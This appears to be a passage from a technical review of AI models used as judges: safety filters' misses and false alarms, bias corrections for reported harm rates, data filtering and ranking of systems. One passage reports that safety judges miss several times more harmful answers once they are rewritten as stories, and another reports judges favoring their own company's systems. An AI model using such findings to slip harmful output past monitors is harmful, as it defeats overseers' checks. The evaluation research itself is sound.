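ShieldGemma misses half of all harmful answers and comes last on the test set. If only 1% of answers were harmful, it would have the highest agreement of the four, because agreement would then depend mostly on false alarms, and it raises slightly fewer than the others. In 10,000 such answers, WildGuard would miss 2 harmful ones and raise 1,188 false alarms, while ShieldGemma would miss 50 and raise 990. WildGuard is the better filter if a miss is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, as it would be for most harms. These rates are rough because each is based on only 50 answers, but the gap between missing 1 harmful answer and missing 25 is too large to be chance.

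Agreement can also stay almost the same while the kind of errors changes. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles, such as a story or a news report, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting almost never changed whether an answer was harmful. When the answers became stories, WildGuard's agreement fell only from 93% to 91%, but it missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers instead of 1 and raised 3 false alarms instead of 6. The HarmBench judge's agreement fell from 83% to 75%, while the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 12% to 36%. LLaMA Guard raised more false alarms and missed slightly fewer harmful answers. A filter for a chatbot that writes fiction would therefore need its own test on stories.

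Some judges err almost entirely in one direction. *SARSteer* (2025) proposes a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests. Its AI judge agreed with human annotators on about 91% of 500 answers. Of the 46 disagreements, 43 were false alarms and 3 were misses. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused the request and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of the danger or a legal alternative. If this judge ran as a filter, it would block some of the most useful refusals.

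The paper also gives the judge's false-negative rate as 3 in 500. That rate should divide the misses by the number of unsafe answers, not by all answers. If only 30 of the 500 were unsafe, the judge missed a tenth of them.

Yang, Huang and colleagues tested seven safety judges on answers to prompts designed to get around safety training. The judges with better recall tended to have more false alarms, and no judge was best on both. Some of the judges can answer "disputed", so the researchers calculated those judges' error rates twice, once counting "disputed" as safe and once as unsafe. This choice is a threshold with only two settings. Counting "disputed" as unsafe can raise recall and false alarms but can't lower either.

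These error rates may differ from those of a deployed filter for two reasons. First, the benchmark has no ordinary, harmless prompts, so every false alarm concerns a safe answer to a risky request. *SARSteer*'s judge struggled with such answers, so false alarms are probably rarer in everyday use. Second, the reference labels come mostly from other language models, and experts checked samples of 20% to 80%, depending on how much the models disagreed.

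Answers from deliberate attacks may be even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that safety judges performed close to chance on them, though its 6,642 human labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged.

### When more than one label is reasonable

The error rates above count every answer as either harmful or harmless. But a sarcastic comment can be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, and a single person may find both readings reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this "rating indeterminacy" in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from disagreement between raters because it can occur even if all raters think alike.

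Most validation studies use forced-choice ratings, in which a rater must pick one label. The alternative is a response set, in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable for a comment, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% think both are. Then "toxic" appears in 50% of the response sets, but in only 35% of the forced choices if the raters who accept both labels split evenly between them.

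One can't infer the raters' response sets from the 35%, because the figure would be the same if nobody saw any ambiguity and 35% of raters found the comment toxic. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is "fully specified", meaning it has a separate option for every combination of labels. A yes/no task becomes fully specified if it adds a "maybe" option and tells raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

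This matters for filters because people want different things done with ambiguous cases. A children's website might block a comment if even a fifth of people could reasonably call it toxic, while a political forum might require a large majority. Guerdan and colleagues' metric for filters, decision consistency, allows for this with a threshold $\tau$. Let $y^J$ be the share of the judge's response sets that include "toxic" and $y^H$ the same share for people. Both block an answer if their share is at least $\tau$, and decision consistency is how often they make the same decision:

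$$C^{\tau} = \Pr\big(\mathbb{1}[y^J \ge \tau] = \mathbb{1}[y^H \ge \tau]\big)$$

With $\tau$ at 40%, people's response sets would block the comment above and their forced choices would let it through.

Forced-choice agreement can also give a higher score to the judge that is worse for the task. For example, 100 comments might include 60 that are clearly harmless, 20 that are clearly toxic and 20 that could reasonably be called either. When forced to choose, people call the ambiguous comments harmless. One judge also sees them as ambiguous but calls them toxic when forced to choose. A second judge sees no ambiguity and calls those 20 comments harmless. Forced-choice agreement is 80% for the first judge and 100% for the second. But if a moderator wants to block everything that could reasonably count as toxic and asks the judges for response sets, the first judge makes the right decision on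 all 100 comments and the second on only 80.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency. Eight commercial language models served as judges and rated every item ten times with each type of prompt. The human ratings came from existing datasets and were all forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modeled people's response sets instead of collecting them. Their model uses one number per task, $\beta$, the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of $\beta$ values taken from what they had measured for the AI judges. For each value, they picked the judge with the best agreement score and checked how much worse its decisions were than those of the best judge available.

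The largest gap was on the toxicity task. Forced-choice agreement ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh out of eight, but Mistral Small had the highest decision consistency, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 30% worse. As in the example with 100 comments, the rankings differed because judges and people resolved ambiguous cases differently when forced to choose. The judges also differed from each other, with $\beta$ for the fluency of summaries ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 across three of them.

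The best choices of judge came from comparing response sets directly, using the average squared difference between the judge's and people's shares for each label. Metrics that reduce each item to one correct label, such as percent agreement and kappa, led to worse choices on average, even when $\beta$ was small. On some tasks, though, standard agreement did lead to the best judge.

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations:

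1. Write rating tasks that tell raters what to do when several labels apply.
2. If that isn't possible, collect response sets and compare those.
3. If forced-choice ratings already exist, collect both types of rating for a small subset and use it to estimate the missing response sets. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as full response sets.
4. If forced choices are all there is, compare the full distribution of labels instead of the majority label. The measure that worked best was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from people's ratings to the judge's, which heavily penalizes a judge that almost never gives a label many people chose. It did nearly as well as response sets until $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

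The 30% figure depends on the modeled human response sets. Nobody measured $\beta$ for the people in these datasets, and it probably varies between items in the same task, whereas the model uses one value per task. But the differences between the AI judges don't depend on the modeled sets. If judges resolve ambiguity in such different ways, most of them must differ from people, however people resolve it. The recommendations also take little extra work, except that collecting response sets may take raters more time.

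### Filtering training data

In data filtering, a developer starts with a large pool of examples and trains a model only on those that the judge scores highly. The positive items are usually the good examples, so precision is the share of kept examples that are good, and recall is the share of good examples that the filter keeps. Low recall often does little harm because the pool has plenty more examples, but low precision means the model trains on bad data.

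Machine translation offers the most direct test of scorers for this job. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, argue that a correlation with human scores tells users little about how well a metric will filter data or choose among translations, and they test the two uses separately. For filtering, they turn each metric into a yes/no classifier with a threshold. A translation counts as good if professional annotators found no major errors and at most about four minor ones. They combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into an F-score that gives precision more weight:

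$$F = \frac{1.5\,P\,R}{0.5\,P + R}$$

A metric with 90% precision and 70% recall gets 0.82, while one with 70% precision and 90% recall gets 0.76.

On Chinese–English translations, the main metrics' F-scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.82, even with the best possible threshold for each. Precision was almost always lower than recall, although the F-score favored precision. For separating near-perfect translations (at most one minor error) from the rest, the best F-score was only 0.68. Part of this drop may come from near-perfect translations being rarer, since precision depends on prevalence here as well. The drop is still a concern for anyone who keeps only the top of a large pool, because the filter then has to separate excellent examples from good ones. The mistakes were fairly mild, in that the bad translations the best metrics let through had about three minor errors too many on average.

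The best thresholds didn't transfer well between datasets. For MetricX-23-QE-XL, one of the strongest metrics, the best threshold for "good" was −3.57 on 2023 data and −5.45 on 2022 data. Thresholds also differed between languages. Perrella and colleagues recommend estimating them from as much labeled data as possible.

For the other use, the metrics correctly picked the best of 15 translations of the same text 30% to 43% of the time. The metric that did this best did not have the highest F-score for filtering, although the top few metrics had similar scores on both uses.

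The choice of human labels also mattered. Perrella and colleagues tested people's overall scores for each translation, from 0 to 100, as if they were another metric. These ratings had particularly low precision and correlated less with the professional error annotations than any automatic metric did. A developer who checks a data filter against quick overall ratings may therefore be using a reference that is worse than the filter.

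### Using the same metric to filter and to evaluate

If a developer uses the same judge to filter training data and then to check whether the trained model improved, the model's score can rise more than its quality. The model may have learned whatever the judge scores highly, including things that people don't care about. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*.

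They trained the same small language model, Gemma 2B, to translate using 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million. One version used random examples, and three others used the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX. All three metrics estimate quality without a reference translation. BLEU, which counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference, played no part in the filtering. These are the results for English to Chinese:

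| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi score | xCOMET score | MetricX score (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.8 | 69.5 | 3.93 | 21.7 |
| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 73.2 | 2.59 | 26.2 |
| xCOMET | 68.5 | 74.8 | 3.30 | 24.2 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 73.8 | 2.44 | 23.1 |

Each metric gives the best score to the model trained on its own selection. A developer who used the same metric for filtering and evaluation would therefore conclude that it was the best filter, whichever metric it was. Filtering beats random choice in all four columns, so it probably helps. It is much harder to tell which filter is best. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection has the best BLEU score, but BLEU is a crude measure of quality.

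Switching to a related metric doesn't solve the problem. The versions of xCOMET and MetricX that use a reference translation also gave higher scores to the model trained on data selected by the reference-free versions, probably because the two kinds have similar designs and training data.

Interference was stronger when a metric selected finished translations than when it filtered training data. Pombal and colleagues had a larger model produce 20 translations of each text and kept the one that COMET, another translation metric, scored highest. The COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but BLEU fell from 44.5 to 40.2. An AI judge, Prometheus 2, showed a similar pattern on Chinese to English. When it selected the translations, its own average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. The drop in BLEU alone doesn't prove that quality got worse, because good translations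 can use different words from the reference. But Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human scores.

Their proposed correction is to predict the score that the metric would have given without interference. They learn how its score relates to the scores of many other metrics, using translations from models that the metric did not influence. For the model in question, they then replace the metric's actual score with the one predicted from the other metrics. The corrected scores ranked translations and systems more accurately than the leading metrics for most of the language pairs they tested. However, any flaw that the other metrics share with the filter will remain in the corrected score.

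## Judges that estimate rates and average scores

When an evaluator uses an AI judge to estimate a failure rate or a win rate (the share of comparisons in which one system's answer beats another's), one mistake doesn't change the estimate if an opposite mistake cancels it.

### How a judge's errors change the reported rate

Let $\pi$ again be the true share of harmful answers, $R$ the judge's recall and $F$ its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share $R$ of the harmful answers and a share $F$ of the harmless ones, so it reports a rate of

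$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

Subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

$$q - \pi = (1-\pi)F - \pi(1-R)$$

The first term is the share of all answers that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are misses. Percent agreement is 100% minus the sum of these two terms, while the bias is the difference between them. A judge with 95% agreement may therefore report exactly the right rate. But Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the reported rate may also be five percentage points too high or too low, unless the true rate is too close to 0% or 100% to allow such an error.

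The two terms cancel at only one prevalence, $\pi = F/(F + 1 - R)$. For judge B from the three-judge example (recall 50%, false-alarm rate 5.6%), that prevalence is 10%. At other prevalences its errors don't cancel:

| True harm rate | Rate that judge B reports |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 18.9% |

A developer who tested this judge on a chatbot with a 10% harm rate would think its estimates were perfect, and would then report six times the true harm rate for a much safer chatbot. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes another judge, which accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. It overestimates the accuracy of systems that are less than 75% accurate and underestimates the accuracy of better ones.

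The judge also makes differences between systems look smaller. If recall and the false-alarm rate are the same for two systems, then

$$\Delta q = (R - F)\,\Delta\pi$$

The factor $R - F$ is called Youden's J. For judge B it is 0.44, so a developer who halved a chatbot's harm rate from 10% to 5% would see the reported rate fall only from 10% to 7.8%.

More judge labels don't remove the bias. If the true rate is 1% and judge B labels 10,000 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5.5% to 6.5%. This interval accounts for the limited number of answers but treats the judge as perfect. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, describe this problem as ignoring uncertainty about the judge's quality. Lee and colleagues simulated their example judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies, and at all but a few of these, the usual interval almost never contained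 the true accuracy.

For numerical scores, the bias is the average difference between the judge's score and the human score, which a correlation doesn't reveal.

### Correcting the rate with recall and the false-alarm rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. When judge B flags 6.0% of answers, the formula gives (0.060 − 0.0556) / 0.444, or 1%. (If the judge happens to flag less than 5.6%, the estimate is negative, and one reports zero.)

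The same formula can test whether a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the judge's rate. If the limit is 5% and the judge has 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, the new limit is 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 8.75%. A system with a flagged rate of 7% could then pass, although it would fail a direct comparison with 5%.

The developer has to estimate $R$ and $F$ from answers that people have labeled, and errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the judge labels $n$ answers, and people have labeled $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless ones, the variance is approximately

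$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(R-F)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2F(1-F)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2R(1-R)}{m_1}\right]$$

Adding judge labels shrinks only the first term in the brackets, because the other two depend on the number of human labels. The sum of the terms is divided by the square of Youden's J, so a small J makes the estimate very imprecise.

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a judge labels 10,000 of them, and people label a random sample of 200, of which 20 are harmful. The formula gives these margins of error for four judges:

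| Recall | False-alarm rate | Youden's J | 95% margin of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.9 | ±3.4 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | ±9.3 points |
| 65% | 35% | 0.3 | ±22.3 points |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | ±69.6 points |

If the developer ignored the judge and just reported the share of harmful answers among the 200, the margin would be ±4.2 points, and only the first judge gives a smaller margin than that.

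Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on both classes, Youden's J must exceed about 0.71 even in the most favorable case, where the true rate is 50% and judge labels are unlimited. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. None of the seven met the condition, though the strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

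The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes used to estimate its error rates, the 95% intervals for six models contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish models whose win rates differ by a few points.

Developers can narrow the interval somewhat by choosing which answers people label. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty usually comes from the false-alarm rate, so most of the labels should go to harmless answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each class and using the results to divide the remaining labels between the classes.

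### Choosing a judge by Youden's J

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a judge by balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2 and therefore ranks judges in the same order as Youden's J. They tested this in 100,000 simulated cases, each with three judges and five AI systems whose violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. They used each of several metrics to choose a judge from a labeled test set, then checked how often the chosen judge was also the best at ordering the systems.

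| Metric used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge |
|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% |
| Percent agreement | 67.5% |
| F1 | 61.7% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages F1 over both classes. Choosing by percent agreement reduced ranking accuracy more than twice as much when violations were very rare in the labeled set as when the classes were balanced. Beyond 1,000 to 2,000 labeled examples, more labels made little difference.

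The exact percentages are hard to apply to real judges. The simulation drew recall and the false-alarm rate at random between 0 and 1, so half of its judges were worse than chance. It also gave each judge the same error rates on all five systems. The sample sizes are also unclear, because the main text mentions 200 judged answers per system and 800 labeled examples, while the appendix gives 2,000 for both.

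Youden's J also doesn't account for random noise. A judge that flags more answers usually has a noisier rate, which makes differences harder to detect. Collot and colleagues' strict judge, described earlier, has a J of 0.61 and their lenient judge has a J of 0.49, so a difference between two systems looks 25% larger with the strict judge. But the standard error of the strict judge's rate, calculated from the paper's counts, is also 24% larger. With the same number of answers, the two judges would therefore detect a small difference about equally well.

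### Combining judge labels with a human-labeled sample

Prediction-powered inference is another way to remove the bias. Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's 10,000 answers. People label a random sample of 200 of the system's answers and pass 70% of them, while the judge passes 78% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high on the sample, so the method subtracts 8 points from 80% and estimates the system's pass rate at 72%.

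This works for numerical scores too, and the developer doesn't need to know recall or the false-alarm rate. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is random, but it can be noisy. If a judge makes many random errors, its average error on 200 answers says little, and the developer would do better to use only the human labels. A refined version, PPI++, therefore gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

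$$\hat\pi = h_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(q_{\text{all}} - q_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $h_{\text{sample}}$ is the human rate on the sample, and $q_{\text{sample}}$ and $q_{\text{all}}$ are the judge's rates on the sample and on the large set. With $\lambda = 1$ this is the calculation above, and with $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the judge. With the best weight and a very large number of judge labels, the variance is

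$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) = (1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(h_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the judge's labels and the human labels for this system. If $\rho$ is 0.6, the judge saves 36% of the human labels, so 640 of them are as good as 1,000 without the judge.

For the four judges in the table of margins, PPI++ would give ±2.7, ±3.8, ±4.1 and ±4.2 points. A bad judge therefore does almost no damage, but it doesn't help either. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes/no labels, no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ if it uses only the labels from the judge and from people, and if the human-labeled answers are a simple random sample.

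Neither high agreement nor an unbiased rate guarantees that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If a system fails 5% of the time and a judge flags 5% of answers at random, the judge agrees with people on 90.5% of answers and reports the right failure rate. But its labels are uncorrelated with human labels, so it doesn't reduce the number needed. The developer can't just trust the judge's rate, because only human labels could show that it is right.

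Prediction-powered inference needs a human-labeled sample with the same mix of answers as the large set. When harmful answers are rare, developers often collect extra ones to measure recall, which changes the mix. If half the answers in judge B's labeled set were harmful, people would flag 50% of them and the judge 27.8%. The simple version of prediction-powered inference would add the difference of 22.2 points to the 6.0% that judge B reports for the safer chatbot, giving 28.2% instead of 1%. The correction formula would still give 1%, because it uses only recall and the false-alarm rate from the labeled set. Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations where the labeled set and the test set had different true rates.

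Both methods correct the judge's rate toward the human rate. But when several labels are reasonable, as in the toxicity ratings that Guerdan and colleagues studied, the human rate depends on how people resolve ambiguous cases.

### Why a judge often saves at most half the human labels

Developers most want to save human labels when they evaluate a new model, which may well be better at the task than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that when the model is better, the judge can save at most half of the labels, even if it grades an unlimited number of answers.

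The theorem applies to answers that are either right or wrong and judges that give yes/no labels. It assumes that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but makes at least as many errors as the evaluated system. For a two-option classification task, this means the judge is no more accurate than the system. For other tasks, the condition concerns how well the judge grades, which may differ from how well it would do the task.

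The limit follows from counting errors. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and the judge also makes 50 errors, so its agreement is 95%. If the judge misses 10 of the wrong answers, it catches the other 40, and its remaining 40 errors are false alarms, so half of its 80 flags are incorrect. If it misses only 5, it catches 45 and raises 45 false alarms, so half of its flags are still incorrect. A judge that makes more than 50 errors has more false alarms than correct flags.

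For yes/no labels, the squared correlation is a product of two differences:

$$\rho^2 = (\text{precision} - \text{failure rate among unflagged answers}) \times (R - F)$$

Precision is at most one half, so the first factor is too. The second is at most 1, so $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half. (If both factors are negative, the same argument works after swapping the judge's labels, because it agrees with the true labels at least half the time.) In the example with 10 misses, $\rho^2$ is 0.37, so the judge saves only 37% of the human labels despite its 95% agreement.

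The limit is looser if the judge makes fewer errors than the system it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many errors, for example, could save up to three-quarters of the labels. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench. These savings were below half of the labels except when the strongest judges of 2024 evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU they were often far below half.

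Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no labels helped a little. The savings rose slightly above half when Llama 3.1 405B judged a somewhat weaker model, but stayed below half when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The theorem for probabilities covers prediction-powered inference but not every unbiased method.

These experiments use old models, but the theorem also applies to newer ones. A new judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half if it makes fewer errors than the system it evaluates. A judge is most likely to be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge.

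### When error rates don't transfer between systems

Measuring recall and the false-alarm rate once and using them for every system would save a lot of human labeling. The correction formula allows this as long as the two rates really are the same for all the systems. If they are $R'$ and $F'$ for a new system, the corrected rate is off by

$$\frac{\pi(R'-R) + (1-\pi)(F'-F)}{R-F}$$

Suppose two chatbots both give harmful answers 5% of the time. The judge has 80% recall on both, but its false-alarm rate is 5% on the first and 10% on the second, perhaps because the second often discusses dangerous topics in a harmless way. The judge would flag 8.75% of the first chatbot's answers and 13.5% of the second's. Correcting both figures with the judge's error rates on the first chatbot would give 5% and 11.3%. The correction would widen the apparent difference from 4.75 to 6.3 percentage points, although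 the true difference is zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this problem with real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to math and biology questions with known correct answers. The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Math | Biology |
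|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate human labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the more accurate model, but the judge's raw labels put Qwen clearly ahead, and the shared correction made the error much worse. The judge's Youden's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the difference. It relies mostly on the human-labeled sample when the judge is this weak, so an unlucky sample may explain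 the overestimate. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed the same pattern.

Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) and J for each system, and the difference in J with a confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, the developer shouldn't share error rates between systems. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing them, though. In math, the interval included zero, but the shared correction still found a clear difference between two almost equally accurate models.

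In Fiedler's simulations, too, a shared correction could be worse than no correction. When J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true difference less often.

A judge's error rates can differ between systems if it favors certain companies' models. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare answers from nine systems on 4,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favored their own company's systems more than the human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 favored its own company's systems less than they did, and GPT-6 Luna strongly favored Anthropic's systems. Vossler and colleagues therefore consider a weaker assumption, that a judge's error rates are constant except when it judges itself. This assumption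 wouldn't allow for Luna's preference for Anthropic's systems.

Han and Kim also tested how many labels it takes to identify the winner of a comparison. In all 23 pairs of systems where one system won at least 60% of the human votes, 100 or fewer human votes were enough to identify the winner reliably. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 judgments in 22 of these pairs. Opus failed to identify the winner in 8 pairs and Luna in 16, even with the largest samples. When a judge gives the system that lost the human vote a win rate above 50%, more judgments only make the wrong result look more certain.

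Error rates can also change with the type of answer. WildGuard, for example, missed six times as many harmful answers after they were rewritten as stories. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimation method that lets error rates differ between groups of outputs. Checking whether the rates differ between systems still requires human labels for each system, which reduces the amount of labeling saved by sharing rates. Fiedler considers it reasonable to reuse a judge's error rates in later evaluations of the same systems once a developer has established that the rates are stable across them.

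## Judges that rank AI systems

When a developer compares AI systems, only the order of their scores matters. In the trivia experiment, judges that were too lenient or too strict with every system still ranked them well. Ranking therefore requires less accuracy from a judge than estimating a rate does. Some judges that disagree with people about single answers still rank systems well, as evaluators often claim, but others rank them badly. The difference depends mostly on whether a judge's errors favor particular systems.

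### From single judgments to a ranking

Usually every system answers the same prompts, the judge scores all the answers, and the evaluator combines the scores into one number per system. The simplest is the mean score. Another is the win rate against the other systems' answers to the same prompts.

Ranking systems by mean score can give a different order from ranking them by the number of prompts they win. Suppose system A scores 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2 on five prompts, and system B scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 9. B has the higher mean, at 7.4 against 6.8, but A wins on four of the five prompts. The mean is the better measure if one terrible answer matters more than several slightly better ones.

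The Bradley–Terry model is a third option. It gives each system a strength $\theta$ and assumes that

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A} + e^{\theta_B}}$$

The evaluator then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. This is useful on Chatbot Arena, where systems face different opponents and a plain win rate would favor systems that faced weak ones. When every system faces every other equally often, win rate and Bradley–Terry give the same order. The model can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

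Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested these methods with 12 language models as judges. They had each judge rank 18 systems on the prompts of two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The choice of method made little difference for strong judges. But when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.56 using mean scores and 0.88 using Bradley–Terry. Gao and colleagues attribute this to weaker judges giving most answers nearly the same score, so that the means barely differ, while comparing answers to the same prompt preserves small differences. Bradley–Terry wasn't always better, though, and for Mixtral 8x7B on Arena Hard it did much worse than the mean (0.27 against 0.67).

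With 18 systems, a judge makes 18 judgments per prompt if it scores each answer separately, but 306 if it compares every pair of answers in both orders. Comparing each system with only one reference system takes far fewer judgments than comparing every pair, and it worked about as well for most of the strong judges. For a fixed number of comparisons, Gao and colleagues got better rankings by using more prompts than by making more comparisons per prompt.

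### Random errors and system bias

Suppose 60% of system A's answers and 55% of system B's answers should pass. A judge misjudges 10% of the answers, and its errors are equally common for both systems and for good and bad answers. It passes 90% of A's good answers and 10% of its bad ones, so A's measured pass rate is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%, or 58%. B's is 54%. The measured gap is four points instead of five, but A still ranks above B.

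Another judge makes half as many errors. It judges all of A's answers correctly but wrongly passes 10% of B's answers. Its overall accuracy is 95%. It scores A at 60% and B at 65%, which is the wrong order.

More answers help only the judge whose errors are evenly spread. The table gives the approximate chance that each judge puts A ahead, assuming the answers are independent samples.

| Answers per system | 90% accurate, errors evenly spread | 95% accurate, errors favor B |
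|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 23% |
| 500 | 90% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 99% | under 0.1% |

If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the biases in the two reported rates, then

$$\text{reported gap} = \text{true gap} + b_A - b_B$$

When a judge ranks two systems, a bias that affects both scores equally cancels out. A bias towards the weaker system reverses the ranking if it is larger than the true gap in quality, so even a small bias can reverse the ranking of two similar systems.

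Vossler and colleagues prove when a judge's labels are enough to rank systems correctly. If the labels are yes/no and the judge has the same error rates on every system, it only needs to be better than chance. If its error rates are different on its own answers, the correct ranking can still be recovered, but only with at least two judges and four systems.

With three or more score levels, constant error rates no longer guarantee the right order. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 3. It is always right about answers that deserve a 1 or a 3, but it gives a 3 to 80% of the answers that deserve a 2, and a 2 to the rest. A system whose answers all deserve a 2 then gets an average of 2.8. A better system, with 40% of its answers deserving a 1 and 60% deserving a 3, gets its correct average of 2.2 and ranks second. Vossler and colleagues prove that with three or more levels there are systems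 whose order no method can recover from the judge's scores alone, even with unlimited answers. In their experiments, judge-based rankings on some benchmarks held up under different assumptions about the judges' errors, but rankings on others, such as the math benchmark Omni-MATH, did not.

### How well judges rank 63 systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these tests of judges as rankers. It tested 48 judge set-ups: eight reward models, and ten language models each used with four prompts. Every set-up scored the answers of 63 systems to 500 difficult instructions. Gera and colleagues turned the scores into rankings and compared them with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, which included 59 of the systems.

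Qwen 2.5 72B produced the best ranking, using a prompt that offered five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Its Kendall's tau was 0.83, so roughly one pair of systems in twelve was in the wrong order. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, ranking systems about as well as language models many times its size.

The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model. Mistral Large reached a tau of 0.81 with the five labels, but its tau fell as low as 0.36 when the prompt asked whether the answer was good and the score was the probability of "yes". Prompts that asked for a score from 0 to 100 had the highest average tau (0.75), followed by prompts that asked for one of the five labels (0.74), prompts that asked for a comparison with a fixed GPT-4 answer (0.71), and yes/no prompts (0.68). The method used to combine the scores into a ranking had no significant effect.

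These results don't prove that scoring is better than comparing, because the comparison prompt had five options, from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". Gao and colleagues found that simply picking the better of two answers usually produced better rankings than a five-way choice.

The human ranking was also based on different prompts than the judges' rankings. The two sets of prompts are similar in kind, but the differences between them could explain part of the disagreement between judges and people.

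### Decisiveness and system bias

Gera and colleagues also compared the judges' win rates with people's for 968 pairs of systems. Many judges exaggerated the differences. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this tendency decisiveness and measure it with a number $\alpha$:

$$w^J \approx F(w^H;\,\alpha)$$

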